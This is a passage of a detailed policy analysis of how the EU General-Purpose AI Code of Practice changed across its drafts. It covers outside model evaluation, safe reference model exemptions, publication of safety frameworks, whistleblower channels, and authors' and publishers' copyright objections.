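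The Chairs explained that they were responding both to participants who wanted stricter requirements than in the first draft and to others who wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which they would need an assessor's permission to release a model. To reassure them, the Chairs made the assessment results due only at release, as part of the Model Report, and let providers disagree with the assessors if they recorded the disagreement.

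The second draft set better terms for the assessors themselves. They were to have enough access, information, time and resources, "the ability to independently report results", and a guarantee that the company would not retaliate against them.

Commitment II.11 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to have outsiders assess a model's systemic risks before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute thought providers would now find it harder to "self-exclude", while WITNESS (2025) objected to the exemptions for in-house expertise and for "similarly safe" models. In its response to the final Code, WITNESS called the third draft "a retreat from default third-party evaluation".

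The wording of the commitment supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view. The second draft required outside assessors only if a provider lacked evidence or expertise, while the third required them unless the provider could show that the model was safe enough. But if expertise alone could exempt a company, as WITNESS's description suggests, the third draft was looser in one important respect, because the largest developers employ many experts. "Retreat" fits best as a comparison with the first draft, which stated no exceptions.

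| Text | Outside testing before release | When a provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft (November 2024) | "Sufficient" testing of every model with systemic risk | No stated exceptions |
| Second draft (December 2024) | Only for some risks | It could show that the model added no risk and had the expertise to assess it, or it found no qualified assessor |
| Third draft (March 2025) | By default | The model was "sufficiently safe" |
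| Final Code (July 2025) | By default, for each systemic risk | The model is similarly safe or safer, or the provider finds no qualified evaluator |

### The companies' objections

Three papers in the German parliament's lobby register show what companies wanted changed. A group of model providers endorsed the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which does not name them. The other two are *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

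#### The law

The companies argued that the AI Act requires them to evaluate their models but does not specify who must do it. *Key Considerations* asks for outside assessment to be encouraged instead of required, citing recital 114, which allows internal or external testing as appropriate. The providers' position paper also treats outside assessment as optional, and says the Code should encourage it only if a model poses additional risk and the company lacks the expertise to assess that risk. Under that proposal, a company with the expertise would never have been encouraged to bring in outside assessors, however dangerous its model.

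The companies were right that the Act does not require outside testing. But somebody has to decide when it is "appropriate", and a code of practice is a sensible place to do that. In the second draft, the Chairs relied on the same recital to set out which cases called for outside assessment. A company that disagrees with the Code on this can decline to sign and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

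#### Too few evaluators

*Key Considerations* argues that compulsory external testing would use up limited safety resources for an uncertain benefit. It says that few outside experts can assess systemic risk at the model level, the science is young, and nobody has well-founded criteria for deciding whether an external test is valid.

Soder and Oueslati replied that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits every year, even though the market for those audits was also immature. They thought new evaluation organisations would enter the market only if they could count on demand. They proposed requiring outside assessment by default and exempting a company only if it found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, and governments to fund new ones and consider setting up their own testing bodies,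 like Britain's AI Security Institute.

This is a good answer to the shortage of evaluators but a weaker one to the immaturity of the tests, because guaranteed demand may produce more evaluators sooner than it produces better tests. Soder and Oueslati asked how AI models could be exempt when even syringes and boilers need third-party assessment. But a boiler inspector knows what pressure a boiler must withstand, while evaluators have no agreed test for whether a model is safe from biological misuse. Immature tests are just as much of a problem when a company runs them itself, though, so they are not a reason to prefer internal testing.

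#### Security and publication

The position paper calls grey-box and white-box access a "red line", along with "non-restrictive" access for outsiders after release. The providers wanted to limit outsiders to an API to protect their security and intellectual property. They also wanted to decide whether to publish results, and argued that giving assessors a right to publish could discourage companies from cooperating.

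The second draft asked companies only to work "towards" giving more evaluators deeper access, after weighing the benefits against the security risks. Each additional person with access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, does increase the risk of a leak. But this is a poor argument against publishing results, because testers can describe a flaw without handing over the model and can delay publication briefly to give the company time to fix it.

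*Key opportunities* suggests other ways to use outsiders after release, such as external research, bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) and responsible disclosure (telling the company about a flaw before publishing it). These are useful, but they find problems when people are already using the model. According to the paper, companies in early 2025 gave selected assessors access to models before or after release, under strict guidelines and confidentiality restrictions. Outside testing therefore already existed, but the Code could make companies do it regularly and on better terms.

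### Testing before release under the final Code

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final safety chapter, Appendix 3.5 requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. In-house expertise does not exempt a company from this requirement, although WITNESS had understood the third draft to allow such an exemption.

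An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company does not control how it reaches its conclusions. To be qualified, it needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. An evaluator that needs access to the company's confidential information must also agree to protect it.

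The company still chooses the evaluator, though it must justify the choice in the Model Report. The second draft proposed a list of assessors recognised by the AI Office, but the final chapter has no such list or accreditation scheme. Without one, a company can choose the least demanding of several qualified evaluators.

The evaluators must receive "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Appendix 3.4 explains what this means:

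- Access can include the model's chains of thought and internal workings, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. The company has to consider the security risks of giving deeper access and protect the model accordingly.
- Information can include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data and earlier test results.
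- At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- The company must provide enough computing power and engineering support, for instance to find software bugs that make the model look less capable than it is.

The Chairs thus rejected the companies' request to limit outsiders to an API, although "as appropriate" leaves unclear how deep the access must be. A company also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, since it could otherwise learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

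#### If the company finds nobody

The Code lets a company release a model without outside testing if it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying those it identifies. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, the four weeks Soder and Oueslati had proposed. Such a call followed by 20 business days of testing takes about eight weeks, so a company that starts looking a week before launch would find it hard to claim that it searched early.

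This exception is a reasonable way to deal with a shortage of evaluators, but it requires little of the company. The company must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain in its Model Report why it qualified for the exception. It does not have to delay the release or look for evaluators again afterwards.

#### What the evaluators do not do

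Under the second draft, outside assessors would have carried out relevant parts of the risk assessment, and the Chairs encouraged companies to have them review the Safety and Security Framework too. The final text can fairly be called a "dilution" because evaluators only have to test the model. They can report that it helps novices with a difficult laboratory procedure, but nobody has to ask them whether the company's limit for acceptable help is too high.

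They also test only for risks that the company has identified as systemic. CDT (2025) and other civil society groups objected to this in March, and their objection still applies.

The rules on publication before release are also weaker. Appendix 3.5 omits the second draft's promises of independent reporting and protection from retaliation. The company must include any available reports from its evaluators in the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Evaluators are supposed to control the publication of their findings, but a confidentiality agreement could prevent them from publishing much.

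Evaluators also cannot block a release. The company must state whether and how their findings influenced its decision, but it may release the model if it judges the risks acceptable. This largely addresses the fear of a pre-approval regime, but it means the AI Office has to notice when a company has ignored a serious warning. The Model Report should help, because it must also describe the access and resources the evaluators received.

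### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The other exception is for a model that is no more dangerous than one the company already knows well. Appendix 2 calls the older model a "safe reference model". It must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The company must also know the model well enough to make the comparison. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, but for others only if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A company therefore cannot use a competitor's closed model as its reference.

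The new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
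3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

For example, a company might release a cheaper, smaller version of its best model. If the small version scores lower on everything and has the same safeguards, more outside testing would probably add little. If the company had trained the small version specifically for hacking and it beat the larger model on cyber benchmarks, it would need an outside test for cyber offence but might still be exempt for biological weapons. A new flagship model with clearly higher general scores would not be exempt for any risk.

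The exemption is therefore much narrower than its name suggests, and companies cannot easily use it for the models that most worried the scientists. But a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The same is true of a later model for which the company found no evaluator. Small increases in risk could also add up if each model in a series became the reference for the next. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, but it doesn't limit the length of such a series.

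If a reference model loses its status, for instance because it turns out to be more dangerous than the company thought, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. People can keep using the exempted model in the meantime.

### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, companies must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to models already on the market. This includes access to the most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can provide access through an API, on their own premises, on special hardware or by letting anyone download the weights. Models that are similarly safe or safer are exempt here too, so researchers have no guaranteed access to a small model even if millions of people use it.

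Researchers apply for access, and the company must publish its criteria for choosing among them. The company may use the test results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on them without express permission.

The measure also forbids legal or technical retaliation, so a company may not sue evaluators or cut off their access because of their testing or what they publish. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

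Under that procedure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. If a university team found a simple way to make a released model write malicious software, the company would normally have about six weeks to repair the safeguard, after which the team could publish even if the company objected.

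This is stricter than the second draft, in which the Chairs suggested a 60-day notice period in a performance indicator. The Chairs also gave researchers access to model versions with fewer safeguards, though the companies had objected to the earlier, vaguer promise of "non-restrictive" access. But they dropped a proposed indicator under which researchers would get access within 30 days of a formal request. The final text sets no deadline for answering applications and does not define how many evaluators are adequate, so a company could slowly approve a handful of applicants and claim to comply.

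The protection from retaliation also appears to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted. A researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary account, without applying first, would have to rely on the company's goodwill or on other laws.

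## What providers must publish, and protection for whistleblowers

Confidentiality agreements can keep outside evaluators' findings about a model private, so everyone else depends on what the company publishes or what its staff are willing to reveal. The Code's second draft required every provider of a model with systemic risk to publish its Safety and Security Framework and its Model Reports, or similar documents. The final text requires only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to deal with systemic risk. Whistleblower protection, a separate commitment in the drafts, is listed in the final text as an example of good company culture.

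### Publication in the second and third drafts

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* unconditionally required providers to publish, "at a minimum", their Frameworks and Model Reports, or similar documents such as system cards, which AI companies typically publish with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. Providers could black out details if publishing them would substantially increase systemic risk, or if the commercial harm was out of proportion to the benefit for society. Under the suggested performance indicators, a provider would publish its Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and each Model Report within five days of the model's release.

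The Chairs had already made concessions to providers, who had complained that the first draft's requirement to publish Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The Chairs allowed companies to remove commercial information and accepted system cards.

In March 2025, before the last days of drafting, the Chairs added the most important qualification to the publication requirement. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The information was supposed to raise public awareness, make society more resilient, or help people detect risks. A provider could comply by publishing its Framework and a summary of each Model Report that covered its methods and results, its reasons for releasing the model, and its safeguards. The Chairs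 acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, but said the condition brought the Code closer to the Act.

Hugging Face's community article *EU AI Act* (13 March 2025) warned that weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller actors. CAIDP objected that providers had to disclose only "contact details". CAIDP's objection leaves out the separate commitment on models with systemic risk, which would have covered the largest developers.

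### The plenary of 3 July and the letter of 4 July

On 3 July 2025 the Commission presented the main changes in the final text at an online "Final Summary Plenary". Participants learned that the public transparency provisions would be deleted because they had no legal basis in the Act.

Six organisations and four individuals objected the next day in an open letter, which the European Writers' Council (2025) published. The Council signed it alongside SaferAI (which rates AI companies' risk management), The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Pour Demain, and the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism. The signatories asked Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, Commissioner Michael McGrath, senior officials and the Chairs to restore the wording of either the second or the third draft. The third draft already contained the necessity condition, so the signatories were evidently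 prepared to accept that condition.

#### The legal grounds

The letter cites several provisions, some of which support its case much more than others. Article 1 of the AI Act sets out the law's purpose, which is to promote trustworthy AI and protect fundamental rights. The signatories argued that people need transparency to make informed decisions and to seek a remedy in court. But Article 1 only helps to interpret other articles and does not oblige companies to publish anything. The same is true of Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which commits the Union to promoting consumers' right to information.

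The signatories also relied on Article 95, under which codes should include elements of the EU's ethics guidelines and promote AI literacy. This was a mistake, because Article 95 deals with codes of conduct for AI systems, while the Code of Practice for models comes under Article 56.

Their best argument rests on Article 56(2)(d), under which codes should cover measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", in proportion to the risks. If publishing a document helps to manage a risk, publication can be one of these measures. The Chairs took the same view in March, when they cited this provision and Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the legal basis for their commitment on public transparency. The explanation at the plenary is hard to reconcile with their position in March.

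However, the Act generally directs safety documents to the AI Office. Providers must give the Office technical documentation on request and report serious incidents to it without undue delay. None of the four duties in Article 55(1) that CSET lists requires publication. Article 53 does require every provider to publish a summary of its training content, so the legislators apparently chose not to require publication of safety documents.

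This is a serious objection to the second draft's unconditional rule. It is less persuasive against the third draft's, which required publication only as a means of carrying out a duty in the Act. The Act does not mention Frameworks or Model Reports either, yet the final Code requires both.

#### The proportionality argument

The signatories then applied the usual EU proportionality test: a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more restrictive than necessary, and not too burdensome for what it achieves. The Chairs had adopted the same test as a drafting principle.

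The signatories argued that publication was suitable because outsiders could then find flaws in a company's risk assessment, develop safeguards and prepare defences. This is convincing for cyberattacks. If a company reports that its new model is good at finding flaws in old industrial software, factories that run it can update it or disconnect it from the internet. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because most people can do little to protect themselves and the details could help an attacker.

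In arguing that publication is necessary, the signatories considered only one milder alternative, providing the documents on request. They said this would make little difference to companies, because anyone who received a document could share its contents. They did not discuss the more obvious alternative, in which the AI Office reads the full documents and warns the public when it has to. If the aim is to inform citizens about risks they never agreed to, publication is necessary. But if the aim is to manage systemic risk, as Article 56 says, the signatories had to show that publication achieves something the regulator cannot achieve alone. The letter does not show this, although there is a good case for it, since the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in mid-2026.

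The signatories' last argument was that publishing the documents would add little work, since companies have to write them for the AI Office anyway. That is true of the paperwork, but companies worry more about what competitors and attackers could learn. Both earlier drafts let providers remove sensitive details, so restoring either version would have addressed much of this concern.

### The final rule on publication

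The safety chapter of the final Code includes a public transparency measure, Measure 10.2. As reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it requires a provider to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to publish | Framework and Model Reports, or similar documents | Framework, and Model Reports or summaries of them | Summaries of both |
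| When it is required | Always | Where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks | If and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate them |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Not listed separately | Required in a summary | Not mentioned |
| Commercial information | Removable if the harm outweighs the public benefit | The same | Removable if sensitive |
| Exempt models | None | None | Those "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |
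| Deadline | 15 working days for Frameworks, five days for Model Reports (both suggested) | None | None |

The condition hardly changed between March and July, but the rest of the measure became weaker. A provider can now summarise its Framework instead of publishing it. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not explain why the company thought the model safe enough to release. Providers may also remove anything that would make their safety or security measures less effective if published, and they may remove sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the public interest.

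#### Who decides what is necessary

Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the provider makes the first decision. Suppose a company's new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and the company offers it only to vetted security firms. The company could argue that these restrictions already reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so it does not need to publish anything. A critic could reply that other companies need advance warning, or that outside researchers might find mistakes in the tests. The words "assess and/or mitigate" allow both of the critic's arguments, but both would have been easier to make if the final text had kept the third draft's references to public awareness and resilience.

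The AI Office can overrule a signatory's reading of the Code when it checks compliance. It receives the Model Report, unredacted except where national security laws require, and can compare it with what the signatory has published. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, so they will find it hard to tell whether a signatory left out something important.

If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send it an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. A model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office has all the details.

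Some accounts of the Code leave out the condition. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies "must publish" summaries. The Future of Life Institute's overview is more accurate, saying that companies should publish them "when needed to reduce risks".

#### Whether the letter changed the text

The signatories wrote on 4 July that the provisions would be deleted, but the Code published six days later included a measure called "Public transparency". The Commission or the Chairs may have restored it in response. Six days was enough time to do so, especially since the March draft already contained the central condition.

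The evidence points the other way, though it is thin. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a summary of the 7 July letter, describes the provisions as "limited" in the final text, which suggests that they had partly survived. Two days later, members of the European Parliament were still complaining about their "removal", so they had apparently not heard of any reversal.

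The Code's structure suggests another explanation. In the third draft, public transparency was one of 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. In the final version, it is only a measure under a commitment called "Additional documentation". Participants who heard that the commitment was being dropped could easily have concluded that the whole requirement was being dropped too. The letter therefore probably changed little or nothing. The Chairs could settle the question, but their confidentiality declaration binds them until July 2030.

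### The letter from five members of Parliament

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* on 9 July, the day before the Code was published, that a cross-party group had sent written questions to the Commission. The IAPP names Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, and says that Voss posted the group's letter on LinkedIn.

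According to Bertuzzi, the five objected to the "last-minute removal" of important parts of the Code, including public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They also asked how the Commission could claim it had followed due process if it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes while most providers had reportedly received the full text.

The published text shows that "removal" overstates what happened to public transparency. The complaint about risk is better supported. The final Code made providers search more carefully for risks to fundamental rights, but it no longer required a tier of unacceptable risk and gave outside evaluators a smaller role than earlier drafts did.

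Parliament's exclusion from the last changes was probably lawful, because Article 56 makes the AI Office and the AI Board responsible for assessing a code. The Chairs had also met a parliamentary working group during the drafting. But if providers saw the full text first, the complaint is reasonable, because the companies that had to follow the Code would have known more about it than the lawmakers whose Act it was meant to apply.

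Two of the five, working group co-chairs Benifei and McNamara, were much more positive about the Code once it was published. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting but, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, thought that the Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, including on transparency, and urged every provider to sign. They may have preferred an imperfect Code that providers would sign to no Code at all.

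### What companies have published

Many companies published their frameworks before they had to. Of the nine whose frameworks the Chairs cited in March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI later signed the Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta had also published a framework but refused to sign. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

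Summaries of Model Reports are harder to track. The Code does not create a public register, and a company that publishes a system card does not have to say whether the card is also meant as the summary under Measure 10.2. If a signatory publishes nothing about a new model, it may have broken its commitment, the model may be exempt, or the company may have judged publication unnecessary.

American law now affects the publication of frameworks more than the Code's condition does. California's SB-53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish their frameworks, and also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer subject to both sets of rules must publish its framework even if it thinks the Code does not require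 this.

The same study is an example of what outsiders can do with published documents. Its researchers worked at SaferAI, which had signed the letter of 4 July, so they had an interest in showing that publication is useful. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

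The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. The Code should help, because it requires a changelog with every Framework update, explaining what changed and why. But the changelog is part of the full Framework, which goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. If companies published only short summaries, researchers could not do a study this detailed.

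Publication has limits because many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its word. The scores are also based on what companies wrote down, so they don't measure what companies did.

### Whistleblower protection in the drafts and the final text

If a company keeps a problem out of its published documents, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to infringements of the Act. The Code's drafters had to decide how much protection to add.

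The first draft covered whistleblowing, but participants wanted it to spell out the directive's main obligations. The second draft therefore committed companies with more than 50 employees to secure channels for written and spoken reports. An impartial person had to acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Chairs encouraged smaller companies to adopt a reduced version. The suggested performance indicators included anonymous hotlines, records of response times, and a written policy explaining how protection varied between jurisdictions. This explanation matters because many employees of the largest providers work outside the EU.

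In the third draft, the Chairs moved the directive's obligations out of the commitment and into a proposed recital, after some stakeholders warned that paraphrasing a law could create a second, slightly different version. In the commitment, providers now promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. They also had to tell their workers at least once a year about the AI Office's mailbox for such reports, if one existed.

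The new commitment was much shorter but stricter in two respects. It applied fully to companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the Chairs said the directive did not cover. It also protected workers who reported a systemic risk, even if nobody had broken the law.

The final Code drops this commitment. Measure 8.3 requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what indicates one. These include leaders explaining the Framework to staff, employees saying in surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company telling workers about its whistleblower policy every year. The last is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true.

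The final text describes retaliation in more detail than the third draft. It lists dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile working conditions, and covers anyone who learned of the risk through work for the company. But the text gives non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, so a company that dismisses a whistleblower has not automatically broken the Code. The AI Office would have to argue that the company's risk culture as a whole was unhealthy, and the company could point to its surveys and training.

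The Chairs' reason for this change is unclear. One industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked for many deletions but not this one. The Chairs may have thought the subject belonged in the directive, which the final chapter expressly leaves in force.

However, the directive does not fill the whole gap. A researcher might think that her employer has set its limit for acceptable cyber risk far too high. Because the Code lets each company set its own limits, there may be no infringement to report, and the directive might not protect her. The third draft's promise would have protected her.

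### The AI Office's reporting channel

In their statement on the day of publication, the Chairs acknowledged that whistleblowers needed more protection than the Code gave them. They called this a legal gap and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. They wanted people who used it to have the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response and clarity about trade secrets and going public. They also wanted the channel to allow anonymous reports.

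The AI Office opened such a channel in late November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. People with no professional connection to a provider have to use a separate complaints form, which is not anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

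The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* promises confidentiality and updates on a report's progress, which is most of the practical arrangement the Chairs had requested. It gives no deadline for a response.

Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning to users that they had no legal protection if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The directive would cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, an engineer who sent the AI Office evidence about a dangerous model had to rely mainly on staying anonymous.

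The third draft's commitment would have applied to signatories during those months. It would have been a promise to the regulator that the engineer could not enforce in court, and the Commission could not fine providers until the same day in August. But a signatory that punished her would clearly have broken the Code.

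## Authors' and journalists' objections on copyright

Associations of authors, performers and journalists objected to each draft of the Code's copyright chapter. By late March 2025, publishers, record companies and film producers had joined them in saying that no Code would be better than the third draft. In the final text, the Chairs tightened the rules on pirate sites and on information about crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. But they dropped the last check on datasets a company gets from someone else, and still gave priority to robots.txt, an opt-out method that many authors cannot use.

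### Text and data mining

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to cover opt-outs under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rights holders have opted out by reserving their rights. The directive's text, as reproduced by the web standards body W3C, requires them to reserve these rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out.

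Suppose a novelist puts a chapter on her website. If Article 4 covers AI training, a company may copy the chapter without her permission unless she has opted out. She would probably opt out through robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages not to visit. The file works only if crawlers follow it, because it cannot block them. It also applies to a website rather than to a work, so the novelist can edit the file on her own site but not on the site of a magazine that published the same chapter.

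### From the first draft to the third

The first draft asked providers to use only crawlers that respect robots.txt and to take reasonable measures to avoid pirate sites, such as those on the EU's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List, according to the law firm Freshfields. It also required providers to pass certain copyright duties on to companies that build on their models. The users' rights association COMMUNIA objected that those companies would have had to filter outputs. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes with approval that the Chairs then dropped both this duty and the reference to the watch list. Some of the early weakening was therefore what a civil society group had wanted.

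The third draft cut eleven measures to six, by the count in Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. Much of this was merging, but some changes weakened the text:

- Providers no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy. The Chairs only "encouraged" them to.
- The second draft had required providers to seek assurances from suppliers of private datasets, and to examine random samples if the assurances were insufficient. Now they had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had followed robots.txt.
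- Providers had to avoid only those pirate sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area had recognised as such, instead of all "widely known" ones.
- Rights holders could complain that a company had broken the Code's copyright section, but no longer that it had trained on their works without permission.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was stricter in two places. It extended the complaints procedure to small companies, and it replaced "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access with a firm promise not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers. Rights holders had thought "efforts" too weak, while COMMUNIA had thought the earlier measure demanded more than the directive does. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggests that the new promise may be an improvement.

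The change on pirate sites caused particular alarm. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rights holders' alliance Rättighetsalliansen warned that courts are slow and pirate sites are numerous. AI companies could therefore, it argued, get almost any book or film from a site that no court had yet dealt with. A company that did so would have complied with this measure but would still have had to show lawful access under the directive.

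### The three protests

#### 17 February: authors and performers

Fifteen organisations representing authors and performers, including screenwriters and musicians, wrote to Commissioners Virkkunen and Micallef about the Code's second draft (European Federation of Journalists, *AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They accused the Chairs of reducing legal obligations to "reasonable and proportionate efforts" and of still favouring robots.txt after unanimous criticism from rights holders. They also doubted the legal basis of the whole copyright chapter, since several member states and academics had questioned whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training at all.

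Another complaint was that the Chairs had exempted small companies from some performance indicators, which might lead those companies to think they were exempt from parts of copyright law. Most of these exemptions concerned paperwork, and they disappeared when the Chairs dropped the indicators in March.

#### 21 March: writers, translators and journalists

The European Writers' Council, the literary translators' federation CEATL and the European Federation of Journalists, which together represent more than 550,000 authors, called the third draft's copyright and transparency measures "toxic". *Not fit for purpose* (European Writers' Council, 2025) lists eight objections.

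One objection was that the piracy measure covered only sites that infringe copyright "on a commercial scale", whereas most sites offering pirated books claim to be non-commercial. The federations had in mind LibGen, a pirate library from which Meta had allegedly used 7.5 million books. Meyer (2025) reports in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that evidence from an American lawsuit showed Meta had knowingly trained on LibGen.

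The federations also feared that opting out would make their members' work harder to find. German public broadcasters had decided not to opt out through robots.txt because doing so lowered their visibility in search results. The Chairs encouraged companies that run search engines to prevent this but did not require it.

The letter is less accurate about what providers had to publish. The federations described a retreat from publishing a detailed copyright policy to an optional summary, but the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had required providers to publish only a summary.

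#### 28 March: the joint statement

A week later, 40 organisations declared that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". In *WE ALL can't support THIS* (European Writers' Council, 2025), they objected to the weaker checks on datasets and to a procedure that did not oblige companies to resolve complaints. They also claimed that the Chairs had entirely removed the transparency requirements on opt-outs. In fact, providers still had to take "reasonable measures" to let rights holders find out about their crawlers, but no longer had to publish the crawlers' names.

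Meyer reported that the Commission told the coalition it would wait for the final draft, the same answer it had given the Act's negotiators.

Preferring no Code was coherent, because the duties in the Act would have applied anyway. In an undated letter to member states' ambassadors (CEPIC, *Coalition's Mail EU Ambassador and Deputy Permanent Representative*), the coalition said it feared that an AI company could cite the Code in a lawsuit as a guide to what copyright law requires. The coalition proposed leaving out the copyright section for the time being so that the rest of the Code could go ahead.

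### Creators and companies

All fifteen signatories of the February letter also signed the statement of 28 March, alongside 25 other organisations. Nineteen of the 40 signatories represent businesses, such as publishers, record labels, film producers and news agencies. Fourteen are associations or unions of creators, and most of the others are societies that collect royalties.

Both sides wanted AI companies to ask permission before using protected works. In February the creators had also written that authors and performers must receive fair pay when someone authorises the use of their works, but the joint statement does not mention pay. The omission matters because a publisher might license its whole catalogue to an AI company and pass little of the money on to its authors.

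Robots.txt also divides publishers and freelancers, because a newspaper publisher controls its own website, whereas a freelance journalist or translator usually does not control the sites where her work appears. News agencies, which sell their articles to other businesses, have the same problem. In *EANA warns of weakening copyright protections*, the European Alliance of News Agencies called the proposed technical solutions unsuitable for them.

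### The French Senate committee

On 14 May 2025, the French Senate's European Affairs Committee supported the creators by adopting the *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). The committee urged the Commission not to endorse a Code that falls short of the Act. It rejected "reasonable efforts" as a standard, both for checking datasets and for preventing models from memorising protected works.

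The senators wanted the Commission to replace robots.txt with a protocol such as TDMRep, which French publishers developed, arguing that robots.txt does not technically prevent mining. That is true, but TDMRep also only expresses a refusal, which a crawler can ignore just as easily. The senators also wrote, incorrectly, that the directive lets rights holders opt out of mining for scientific research.

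In their comments on the separate template for the summary of training content, they opposed a plan under which providers would list only 10% of the websites used for each type of data, and at least 5% of the datasets from non-public databases. An author whose blog was among the other 90% could not learn from the list that it had been used. The committee wanted providers to publish at least every web address and the date of collection.

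### The complaint that the chapter went too far

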